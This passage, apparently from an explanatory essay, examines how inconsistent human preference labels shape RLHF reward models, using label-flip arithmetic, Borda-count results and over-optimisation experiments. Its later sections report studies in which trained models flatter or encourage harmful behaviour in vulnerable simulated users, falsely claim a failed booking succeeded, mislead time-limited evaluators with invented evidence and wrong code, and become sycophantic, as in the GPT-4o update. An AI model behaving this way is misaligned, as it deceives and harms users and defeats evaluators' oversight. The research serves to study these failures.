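A reviewer on the project also complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, Tom's Hardware reports. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai reports, more mildly, that OpenAI updated the guidelines frequently and that some requirements were hard to reconcile. Both accounts apparently rely on the same person, who spoke to 404 Media, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The complaint is plausible, since Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged similar problems in a much smaller project, but it does not show how large the changes were or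 whether they altered many scores.

Frequent changes to the guidelines matter if the developer pools labels from different versions. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer the warmer of two answers under one version, but only 30% do after a warning about sycophancy is added. With equal numbers of labels from each version, 55% of the pooled labels favour the warmer answer, and the fitted score gap is only 0.2. The reward model would score the answers as almost equally good, although most raters preferred the warmer answer under the first version and the other answer under the second. If the developer records which version each rater used, it can separate the two sets of labels or discard the older one.

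### Changing the standard on purpose

Röttger and colleagues showed that guidelines can change how much raters agree. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) measured how people's standard for choosing affects the reward a program learns from their choices.

Participants compared pieces of a program's behaviour. One group learned to prefer the piece that collected more reward, which the researchers call the partial return model. Another learned to prefer the piece with less regret, meaning its decisions were closer to the best possible ones. A control group learned neither standard. In an invented example, one delivery van starts next to its destination but wanders before arriving, while a second starts far away and takes the best route but hasn't arrived when the clip ends. Someone who counts rewards prefers the first van because it made a delivery, while someone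 who judges the decisions prefers the second.

Both trained groups' choices matched their assigned standard more closely than the control group's did. With a learning method based on regret, labels from the group trained on regret also led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's labels did. Training raters to use a standard can therefore improve the learned reward, at least when the learning method assumes the same standard.

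This is encouraging for rules that a developer can state exactly. The researchers knew the true reward in their task and could calculate which choice each standard required, but no one can calculate that for warmth or tact. The experiment also doesn't compare two versions of a chatbot's guidelines. A developer could do that by randomly assigning raters to an old or a new version, giving both groups the same answers, and training a separate reward model on each group's labels. If these reward models differed more than models trained on labels from two groups using the same version, the extra difference would come from the change in the guidelines.

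## What a reward model learns from inconsistent labels

Once a developer pools the labels, a misclick looks the same as a choice by a rater who didn't know the subject or who read the guidelines differently. The pattern of these mistakes and differences matters more than their number in determining whether the fitted scores still rank the better answer first.

### Labels that flip at random

Suppose that 90% of careful raters would choose answer A over answer B, but that each label has a 25% chance of ending up the wrong way round. With $p$ for the true share and $e$ for the chance of a flip, the share of labels favouring A is

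$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p,$$

which here comes to 70%. The fitted score gap shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85, but A stays ahead. It would stay ahead at any flip rate below 50%, because $1-2e$ is then positive. Raters who toss a coin on some items are a special case of this: if they guess on half the items, a quarter of the labels flip.

The main drawback of random flips is that the developer needs more labels. When 70% of labels favour the better answer, a majority vote needs a little over 30 labels to be as reliable as a vote of five labels when 90% favour it.

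The flips don't have to be equally likely in both directions. A rater who tends to choose the left-hand answer might err on 10% of pairs when the better answer is on the left and on 40% when it is on the right. If the rating screen places the answers at random, the rater errs on 25% of pairs overall, and the result is the same as above. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a general equivalence of this kind, based on the fact that swapping two answers also swaps the label. Random placement doesn't remove a bias towards long answers, however, because an answer's length doesn't depend on its position.

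### When more labels make the error more certain

Return to the two answers about a child's dose of painkiller, where the wrong dose comes in the more convincing answer. Suppose that 20% of the raters are pharmacists, who choose the correct answer 95% of the time. The other 80% go by appearances and choose it only 35% of the time. The correct answer then gets

$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.35 = 0.47$$

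of the labels, so the wrong answer earns the higher reward. With 101 labels, the correct answer would still win by luck about 27% of the time. With 1,001 labels its chance falls to about 3%, and it keeps falling as the dataset grows.

The correct answer would win if pharmacists made up more than a quarter of the raters, or if the developer counted each pharmacist's label twice, which would raise that answer's share to 55%. But pooling the labels removes the information about who gave each one. Some models are designed to recover part of this information by estimating each rater's reliability separately.

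### A third answer can change the order of the first two

Pooling raters' labels can produce odd results even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. So 60% prefer A to B, and the same 60% prefer A to C. Yet if raters compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score, 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C.

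| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---:|---:|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

With only one pair, the model could match the observed share exactly. Three answers produce three shares, but once two of the score gaps are fixed the remaining gap follows from them, so the model can't match all three. Training stops when the gradients on each score cancel, which happens when

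$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b) \quad \text{for every answer } a,$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. Each answer's predicted wins must therefore equal its actual wins in total, though not against each rival. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so its total must be higher too. The scores therefore rank answers by the average share of comparisons they win: 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C.

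A Borda count would give the same ranking. In this voting method, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. With 100 raters, B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model that pools the labels ranks answers by their Borda counts, whatever the hidden context is. "Hidden context" is their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input, including the rater's identity, knowledge, mood and reading of the guidelines. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the Borda count result to direct preference optimisation.

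*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the theorem's correspondence is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer any score. Real datasets contain only a few comparisons per prompt, and the reward model fills the gaps by generalising from other prompts. The Borda count therefore indicates which way pooling shifts the reward, but it won't reliably predict the score of a particular answer.

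### What follows from the Borda count

The developer's choice of answers to compare can change which one earns the highest reward, even if no rater's preferences change. If raters never see C in the example above, A beats B by 60 to 40 and earns the higher reward. If the developer samples A and B equally often, A comes first when C makes up less than 20% of the sampled answers, and B comes first when C makes up more.

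Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater, in which raising a third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two. The reversal occurs even with infinitely many labels.

They also found the effect in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people about how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next vehicle. The researchers treated the five replies as competing answers and the three political groups as types of rater. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although no group ranked it first. When the researchers moved 20% of the sampling weight between the options, another option came first. Survey options are not chatbot answers, and the researchers had to assume a formula to estimate how strongly each group felt. But the example shows that real opinions can be divided so that the winner depends on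 sampling.

A Borda count also favours answers that few people dislike. Shirali and colleagues call one version of this "mediocrity promotion". In their example, one type of user strongly wants long summaries, another strongly wants short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries come first, although the long and short ones have higher average value, but they win only 50.3% of their comparisons against either rival. A reward model would therefore score all three almost equally, and the more serious loss is that its scores no longer reflect how much some users care.

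Whether compromise is a fault depends on the case. In the three-answer example, A is the last choice of 40% of raters, while everyone ranks B first or second. Many people would consider B the fairer choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how the Borda count smooths over sharp disagreement but can override a majority in doing so. Developers who want majorities to prevail can change the training procedure. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed this year that suitable weights on the Bradley–Terry loss can make the scores respect pairwise majorities. That would put A first here, but it wouldn't put the correct dose of painkiller first, because the majority chose the wrong one.

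Pooled comparisons also lose information about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. In their example, 20% of users have low incomes and gain 20 points each from hearing about the grant, while the others lose 1 point each because the advice takes longer to read. Mentioning the grant therefore gains the average user 3.2 points. But if each user prefers the response that benefits them more, 80% of the labels go against mentioning it, and the response that mentions the grant gets a reward 1.39 lower than the one that doesn't.

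If the grant were worth only 2 points to each low-income student, including it would lose the average user 0.4 points, so leaving it out would be better on average. But the labels would be the same, so no algorithm could tell the two situations apart from the labels alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for raters who always choose the answer they value more. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to raters who sometimes choose the answer they value less, provided the labels are anonymous.

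Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a Borda count gives their preferences less weight than an average would. Developers have to decide how much the strength of a preference should matter, but a developer who pools comparisons has already made part of that decision.

Finally, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who rank A, B, C report A, C, B instead, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A comes first with 60%. Raters would rarely know enough about their colleagues to plan this, so it is probably a smaller problem for ordinary paid work than for a public feedback button that an organised group could target.

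### One reward for two standards

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context with HH-RLHF, the dataset from Anthropic's 2022 project. In half of it, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on the whole dataset, without including which standard applied to which label.

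Each reward model then scored a safe and a harmful reply to jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the combined model. On ordinary requests, the combined model picked the more helpful answer 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 49.5% for the harmlessness model.

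The figures show that two clear sets of instructions can turn into one ambiguous reward. They don't measure how often a finished chatbot would comply, because these reward models were not used to train one. In this case the developer knew which standard each rater had used and could have trained two reward models. When raters privately read the same instruction in different ways, the developer has no record of which reading each rater used.

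### Reward models on divided pairs

If a reward model could learn each pair separately, disagreement among raters would shrink the gap between its scores for the two answers, and an even split would reduce the gap to zero. *Diverging Preferences* tested whether this happens in practice by training reward models on each of the two datasets whose disagreements it had analysed. The models were based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model. For each dataset, one version learned from the majority verdict on each pair and another from every rater's label. The researchers then measured how strongly each model favoured one answer on 500 new pairs.

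| New pairs from MultiPref | Trained on majority verdicts | Trained on all labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raters agreed on the better answer | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Raters diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Most raters called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The numbers are the model's average predicted probability that a rater would prefer the answer it scored higher. They measure how decisive the model was, whether or not it was right. When trained on majority verdicts, the model was about as decisive on pairs that divided the raters as on pairs they agreed on. This is unsurprising, because a three-to-one verdict and a four-to-nil verdict produce the same training label.

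Training on all the labels should have corrected this, but it lowered the model's confidence by a similar amount whether people had agreed or disagreed about a pair. The dissenting labels acted much like random flips, shrinking the gaps between answers' scores in general. The model did give smaller gaps to ties, so it had learned something about which answers were similar in quality, but it had learned little about which ones people disagree on.

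Raters probably disagree often over length and layout. A reward model can easily detect these features, and it may give them a large weight if most raters like them. It would then score a long answer with headings much higher than a short one, even on prompts where raters disagree about whether length and headings make an answer better.

A developer therefore can't use a small reward gap as a warning of disagreement. The researchers measured how well small gaps identified pairs on which raters significantly preferred opposite answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. They predicted individual raters' choices with ordinary accuracy, 65% to 68%, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Distributional reward models, which estimate a spread of scores for each answer, did better.

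The result is less clear-cut for another type of reward model, which learns from the 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2. Trained on combined scores, this model scored the two answers in a pair an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. The gap on disagreements was still much larger than the 0.86 points for ties.

A language model used to judge answers in MultiPref picked a winner about as often when human raters disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When raters disagreed about whether the chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer who replaced the human raters with this judge would get more consistent labels, but those labels would hide the raters' disagreement about when to refuse.

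### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice between two answers can also create a winner when people would accept either one. For example, one chatbot might say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another might say 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. Both answers have a reasonable basis.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge answers separately instead of comparing them. The 107 prompts came from topics in local online discussions, such as religion, labour and the use of Malay at work. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three answers as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. The researchers told participants that there was no single correct answer and that they could accept all three or none.

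On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three people. Choosing a single winner would discard at least one other answer that a majority accepted. It would also exaggerate the differences between positions. Answers in the first position won on 57 prompts and those in the third on only 14, but a majority accepted the first on 79 prompts and the third on 73. Part of that exaggeration comes from how the researchers broke ties, since 41% of the prompts had no unique winner.

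The 79% is weaker evidence of shared opinion than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they judged (625 of 963). If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, each answer would have had a 72% chance of majority support, and at least two of the three would have had it on about 80% of prompts. The result is similar for unanimous support, which more than one answer received on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance. The written reasons suggest that participants did not choose at random, but the counts alone don't show that they agreed on which answers were acceptable.

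The study does establish that people often find more than one answer acceptable. Participants judged answers in sets of three, and in 70% of cases they accepted at least two. A comparison would have recorded which of these they preferred, but not that both were acceptable. It would also have recorded a choice between two good answers in the same way as a choice between two bad ones.

Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. A Bradley–Terry model can give two answers almost equal scores if people like them about equally, rather than keeping only one winner. The most information about raters' preferences is lost when a developer reduces each prompt to one preferred answer before training, or when policy training later exaggerates a small gap in scores.

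### When averaging works

The argument for pooling raters' judgments is that many individual deviations cancel. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this for differences in taste as well as mistakes. Suppose a rater's opinion of an answer equals the answer's average value plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer (with some mild conditions on its shape), the learned scores rank the answers by average value. In the Pell Grant example, the deviations don't follow the same distribution, because income has a much larger effect on how people value one answer than on how they value the other.

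Experiments with artificial mistakes largely support the argument. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping 0% to 50% of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, a model based on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, was right on more than 61% of pairs, and it fell to chance only at 50%. The score gaps shrank steadily as more labels were swapped, which the formula for random flips predicts.

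*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar robustness on HelpSteer2. Adding 25% random noise lowered a reward model's score from 0.843 to 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better answer. At 100% noise the model learned essentially nothing, which suggests that the researchers replaced labels with random ones. Random labels are often correct by chance, so 25% noise was probably a milder test than swapping 25% of the labels.

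In *Aligning to Illusions*, a reward model trained on noise tended to give longer answers higher scores. Half the labels had been swapped at random, so they contained no information about quality, and with unlimited data every answer should have received the same score. The correlation between score and length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels, although the two figures may use different correlation measures. A reward model trained on noise can thus learn to reward a simple feature of the text, which gives the policy a consistent pattern to exploit.

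Labeling mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more mistakes. It estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, though some of these may reflect honest differences among raters. If that figure were right and every label were equally likely to be flipped, a true preference of 90 to 10 would appear as 59 to 41.

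When labels flip more often for some pairs than for others, the ranking of the answers can change even if no majority reverses. Suppose that 60% of careful raters prefer A to B, 90% prefer A to C and 85% prefer B to C. A wins 75% of its comparisons on average and B wins 62.5%, so A ranks first. Now suppose that A and C are both long and technical, and that raters mix them up so often that 40% of the labels for that pair flip. A still beats C, but only by 58% to 42%. A's average falls to 59%, below B's 62.5%, so B ranks first.

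Uneven flips also did more damage in an experiment with direct preference optimisation. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on the pair of answers. The quality of the trained policy's answers fell quickly as the share of flipped labels rose, both with this method and with SimPO, a related one. The different training methods may partly explain the contrast with the reward-model experiments. Even so, the result suggests that a system that tolerates uniform flips may not tolerate as many mistakes from real raters, who make more of them on difficult pairs.

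## How inconsistent rewards lead to gaming

A reward model can rank most pairs of answers correctly and still be easy to game. Accuracy tests cover typical answers, but training moves the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, which are more likely than typical ones to be overrated. Inconsistent labels could add to this problem because they leave errors in the reward model and come from people who are not all equally easy to persuade. When raters disagree about substance, their opposite judgements may also cancel out, which would leave a reward that depends mostly on style.

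### Selecting for errors

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that an answer's score is the sum of its quality and an error, and that these are independent normal variables with standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the best of 100 scores is about 3.55 on average. Quality and error contribute equally to it, because

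$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s = \frac{s}{2}.$$

About 1.77 of the chosen answer's score therefore comes from quality and 1.77 from error. A perfect reward model would have chosen an answer with a quality of 2.51, so the errors reduce the benefit of selection. Selection still helps, because the chosen answer's average quality rises from 1.09 with 10 answers to 1.77 with 100 and 2.29 with 1,000. Quality keeps rising with the score, so over-optimisation never begins.

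Quality can fall if a few errors are very large. Suppose a reward model is exact except on one answer in 1,000, which gets 10 extra points for a quirk unrelated to its quality. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has an average quality of about 2.3, because fewer than a tenth of the sets of 100 contain such an answer. With 1,000 answers, 63% of the sets contain one and it outscores all the normal answers, so average quality drops to about 1.4. This is a crude version of a heavy-tailed error, where extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution.

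Scoring errors can also favour bad answers. If each point of lost quality adds an average of 1.5 points of error to the score, worse answers score higher. This could happen when omitting a necessary warning makes an answer slightly less accurate but sound much more confident.

Random labelling mistakes can teach a reward model to reward irrelevant quirks, because real datasets contain few examples of any particular quirk. With unlimited labels, uniform flips would only shrink the score gaps between answers. Suppose an irrelevant phrase appears in one answer of each of ten pairs, and the raters guess which answer is better. The answers with the phrase will win at least eight of the ten comparisons about 5.5% of the time. A reward model trained on data with 1,000 such phrases could learn to reward about 55 of them, even though the raters' guesses were unbiased.

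Inconsistent labels also shrink the gaps between scores, which can make these accidents matter more. In the earlier example, flipping a quarter of the labels reduced a gap from 2.20 to 0.85. To change the policy as much as before, the developer has to weaken the penalty for drifting from the starting model by a factor of about 2.6, which multiplies the effect of the reward model's errors by the same factor.

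### The AlpacaFarm experiment

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct test of whether inconsistent raters cause over-optimisation. The researchers had both people and simulated raters label pairs of answers. The simulated raters were language models instructed to choose the better answer. The human labels came from 16 crowdworkers who had passed a test. One set of simulated labels came from 13 raters that used different models and prompts, and the researchers flipped 25% of these labels at random. Another set came from a single GPT-4 rater set up to give the same verdict every time.

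The researchers then optimised a 7-billion-parameter language model increasingly strongly against a reward model trained on each set, using best-of-$n$ sampling, reinforcement learning and other methods. They measured how often the language model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model. They also measured how often one label from each source contradicts the majority of three others, which they call the source's variance.

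| Source of labels | Variance | Win rate as optimisation increases |
|---|---:|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Rises, then falls |
| 13 simulated raters with 25% flips | 0.43 | Rises, then falls |
| 13 simulated raters without flips | 0.26 | Keeps rising |
| One GPT-4 rater | 0.10 | Keeps rising |

Reinforcement learning gave its best results after 40 to 80 of 390 steps, both with human labels and with the noisy simulated ones. The result for 13 raters without flips comes from a follow-up experiment that used only best-of-$n$ sampling. In that experiment, over-optimisation also seemed to appear when the researchers flipped some of the single GPT-4 rater's labels, though it was strongest with both flips and 13 raters. Flipping 25% or 35% of the labels caused it, but flipping 17.5% did not.

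Random error therefore had a much larger effect than variety among the raters. However, the simulated raters differed mainly in which language model they used, which is a poor substitute for differences in expertise, time pressure or interpretation of the guidelines. This kind of variety was harmless by itself, but the kinds found among people may not be.

The noisy simulated results also resemble the human results partly by design. Dubois and colleagues chose a noise level of 25% because it was the lowest they tried that produced over-optimisation. Real error rates are uncertain. Estimates for five public datasets in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* range from 1.4% to 48%.

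A more serious problem is that the judge changed with the source of the labels. People judged the models trained on human labels, the 13 simulated raters judged those trained on their labels, and GPT-4 judged those trained on its own. If GPT-4 favors a certain style, a policy that exploits this will win more often when GPT-4 is the judge. The steadily rising win rate could therefore mean either that the policy was not gaming its reward or that the judge couldn't detect the gaming. The change of judge does not explain the effect of the flips as easily, because the researchers left flips out of their evaluations. Adding flips to the 13 raters' labels changed the training data but apparently not the judge.

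Dubois and colleagues also had people judge models from both simulated conditions. The starting model won 44% of its comparisons. Training on the consistent GPT-4 labels raised this to 50%, while training on the noisy labels left it nearly unchanged at 43%. The researchers tested only one version of each model, so the result doesn't show whether people would have seen a decline with more training on the GPT-4 labels.

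The best model in this comparison, with a win rate of 55%, learned from human labels, although these were much less consistent than GPT-4's. The human labels had an advantage because people also judged the models. Still, consistency clearly mattered less here than learning from the people whose preferences the model had to satisfy.

### Later tests with a common judge

Later experiments avoid the problem of different judges by using one large "gold" reward model in place of true human preferences. The gold model labels the training pairs, the researchers flip some of the labels, and the gold model then scores the final policies. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* to train small reward models on 46,000 prompts, with either none or 25% of the labels flipped.

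Choosing the best of up to 12,500 answers by the average score of five reward models led to over-optimisation with flipped labels but not with clean ones. This is good evidence that flips add errors that the policy can exploit. Averaging probably failed because all five models had learned from the same flipped labels and differed only in their random starting points and data order. It could remove errors peculiar to one model, but not errors that all five had learned. Methods that also penalised disagreement among the models avoided over-optimisation in best-of-$n$ sampling with either set of labels.

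Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, found a similar contrast with reinforcement learning. They trained one reward model on clean labels and another on data with 30% of the labels flipped. The gold score of the policy trained with the clean reward model kept improving, while the other policy's score declined late in training. In a comparison of answers, the clean-reward policy had a win rate of 74.3% and the noisy-reward policy 48.7%. The noisy-reward policy also drifted further from the starting model, which may explain some of its decline, although the noise could itself have caused the drift.

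Zhang and colleagues also studied naturally occurring inconsistency in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They selected the half of the pairs whose predicted preferences fluctuated most during training, many of which people also find hard to judge. A policy trained with a reward model based on this half won 25% of its helpfulness comparisons and lost 47%. A policy trained using the half that was easiest for the reward model to fit won 41% and lost 22%. The difference supports the idea that unclear labels weaken the reward, but the halves also contain different prompts and answers, so label quality may not explain the whole difference.

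Noisy labels can lower a policy's quality without causing more gaming. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), flipping 15% of the labels reduced the gold score of every training method tested. Weaker guidance from the reward model would lower these scores even if the policy exploited no errors. The paper also reports a clear case of over-optimisation without added noise, in which human evaluators saw an ordinary policy improve over 79 steps and then decline severely by step 158, while the learned reward kept rising.

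As noted earlier, reward models still do well on standard tests when many of their training labels are randomly flipped, and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports the same result. This doesn't contradict the over-optimisation results, because standard tests compare ordinary answers. Choosing the best of 12,500 answers gives much more weight to rare errors, and reinforcement learning can produce answers unlike any in the test.

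### Raters who are easier to sway

Averaging over many people offers little protection against gaming if the policy can tell users apart. Suppose that 2% of users are easily swayed. They approve of a flattering answer 90% of the time and an honest one 40% of the time, while other users approve of the flattering answer 10% of the time and the honest one 80% of the time. If everyone gets the same answer, users approve in 79.2% of conversations when it is honest and 11.6% when it is flattering. A policy that flatters only the easily swayed users gets approval in 80.2%. Approval among those users more than doubles, but the average rises by only one percentage point, so a developer who watches the average would probably miss the change.

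Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found this behaviour with simulated users. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained language model, and trained it further on the users' approval of its replies. In one scenario, simulated users discussed problems such as substance abuse with a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most approved of sound advice, but some approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour.

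Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated, the policy learned to encourage these users and behaved appropriately with the rest. It identified them from personal details in the conversation. In one comparison, the trained model gave opposite advice when the user's situation was almost identical and only the description of their character changed. Results were similar when the details did not directly describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

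Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Filtering the training data could also make the behaviour subtler. In a travel-booking scenario where the booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. After the researchers used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip.

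Williams and colleagues used simulated users and wrote the instructions that made some of them approve of bad advice. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to find and exploit a small group of vulnerable users. It doesn't measure how many such people exist or how often commercial chatbots exploit them. The result also applies less directly to paid raters, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it. Projects like Anthropic's in 2022 are an exception, because the raters judged their own conversations with the model.

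A policy that has no information about individual raters can still exploit tactics that win over more raters than they put off. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one includes an invented web link. If 30% of raters are impressed by the link, 10% check it and reject the answer, and the rest choose at random, the answer with the link gets 60% of the labels. The resulting score gap is only 0.4, but with the weak drift penalty of $\tau = 0.2$ used earlier, a policy that started out including such links half the time would come to include them 88% of the time.

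### Raters who are short of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge whether a model's outputs were correct, using outputs from before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning. In a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, along with the model's argument for it. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests.

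The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward learned from judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward learned from general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest available tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
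|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness, but evaluators approved their work more often. In the reading task, evaluators had only two answers to choose from, so random guessing would approve a wrong answer half the time. After training, the model's arguments led evaluators to approve wrong answers more than half the time.

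Before training, the reading model sometimes made up irrelevant evidence, and its arguments could contradict themselves. After training, its evidence was more convincing, and its reasoning was consistent even when it led to the wrong answer. In one case, it supported a claim about academic publishing with invented quotations full of precise economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests the students wrote.

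Two checks make it more likely that the imperfect reward caused this. Less effort by evaluators doesn't explain the extra mistakes, because they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

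The experiment provides less evidence about differences between raters. Depending on the task and reward, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after training, which suggests a weakness that most of them shared. The researchers did not compare evaluators of different ability or vary the time limit. Their results show that a policy can learn to exploit the limits of a whole group, but not that it benefits when some people are easier to mislead than others.

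### When judgements of substance cancel

Suppose half the raters want firm advice and half want gentle advice, equally strongly, while all of them slightly prefer answers with headings. In the pooled labels, firm and gentle answers each win half the time. Answers with headings win 62% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.5. With $\tau = 0.2$, training would move a policy from using headings half the time to using them 92% of the time, without changing its advice. Because the raters' disagreement about substance cancels out, the policy can raise its reward only by changing its style.

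The idea that inconsistent rewards lead to gaming is an inference from how pooling works, and the evidence for it is indirect. In the AlpacaFarm data, people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time. Choosing the best of 16 answers by the learned reward about doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters. But longer answers may also contain more useful information, and answers would probably have grown longer even if the raters had agreed about the substance.

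*Diverging Preferences* found that raters also disagree about style, especially length, so those preferences partly cancel too. Chi and colleagues' study of replies to people in distress is closer to what the argument predicts, because ordinary raters found replies with different advice similarly helpful. But the raters often failed to notice the difference in advice, which could have the same effect as disagreeing about it.

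Researchers could test this argument directly by training one reward model on labels from raters who agree about substance and another on labels from raters who disagree about it, after matching the two groups on style preferences. If the argument is right, length and layout should account for a larger share of the score differences in the second model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One well-known case of rewards favouring pleasing answers involved ratings from ordinary users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

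The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changing the weights of reward signals can turn a penalty for flattery into a reward, even if no one changes their judgement. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and user feedback adds 2. With weights of 80% and 20%, flattery loses 0.4 points, but with weights of 60% and 40%, it gains 0.2.

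Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company chose the users' ratings over the experts' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

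The expert testers and the users judged by different standards. The testers had studied OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, which discourage sycophancy, while users were reacting to the answers they had just received. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The disagreement between the two groups was therefore a useful warning, and averaging their ratings would have hidden it because users far outnumbered testers.

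The episode is weaker evidence that inconsistency among users caused the sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish individual ratings or say how much users disagreed. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, a systematic error that many users could share. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. It is therefore unclear whether the model adapted its flattery to particular people, as models did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. Because the update combined several changes, it is also impossible to tell from the public account how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

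### Gaming consistent raters

A policy can game perfectly consistent raters too, for example if they all like web links and nobody opens them, and this is the main objection to blaming inconsistency. Gao and colleagues, whose experiment Coste and colleagues later built on, found over-optimisation even though their labels contained no added noise. In the programming task that Wen and colleagues set, the trained model misled the students even though the reward was completely consistent, because the same program always passed or failed the same two tests.

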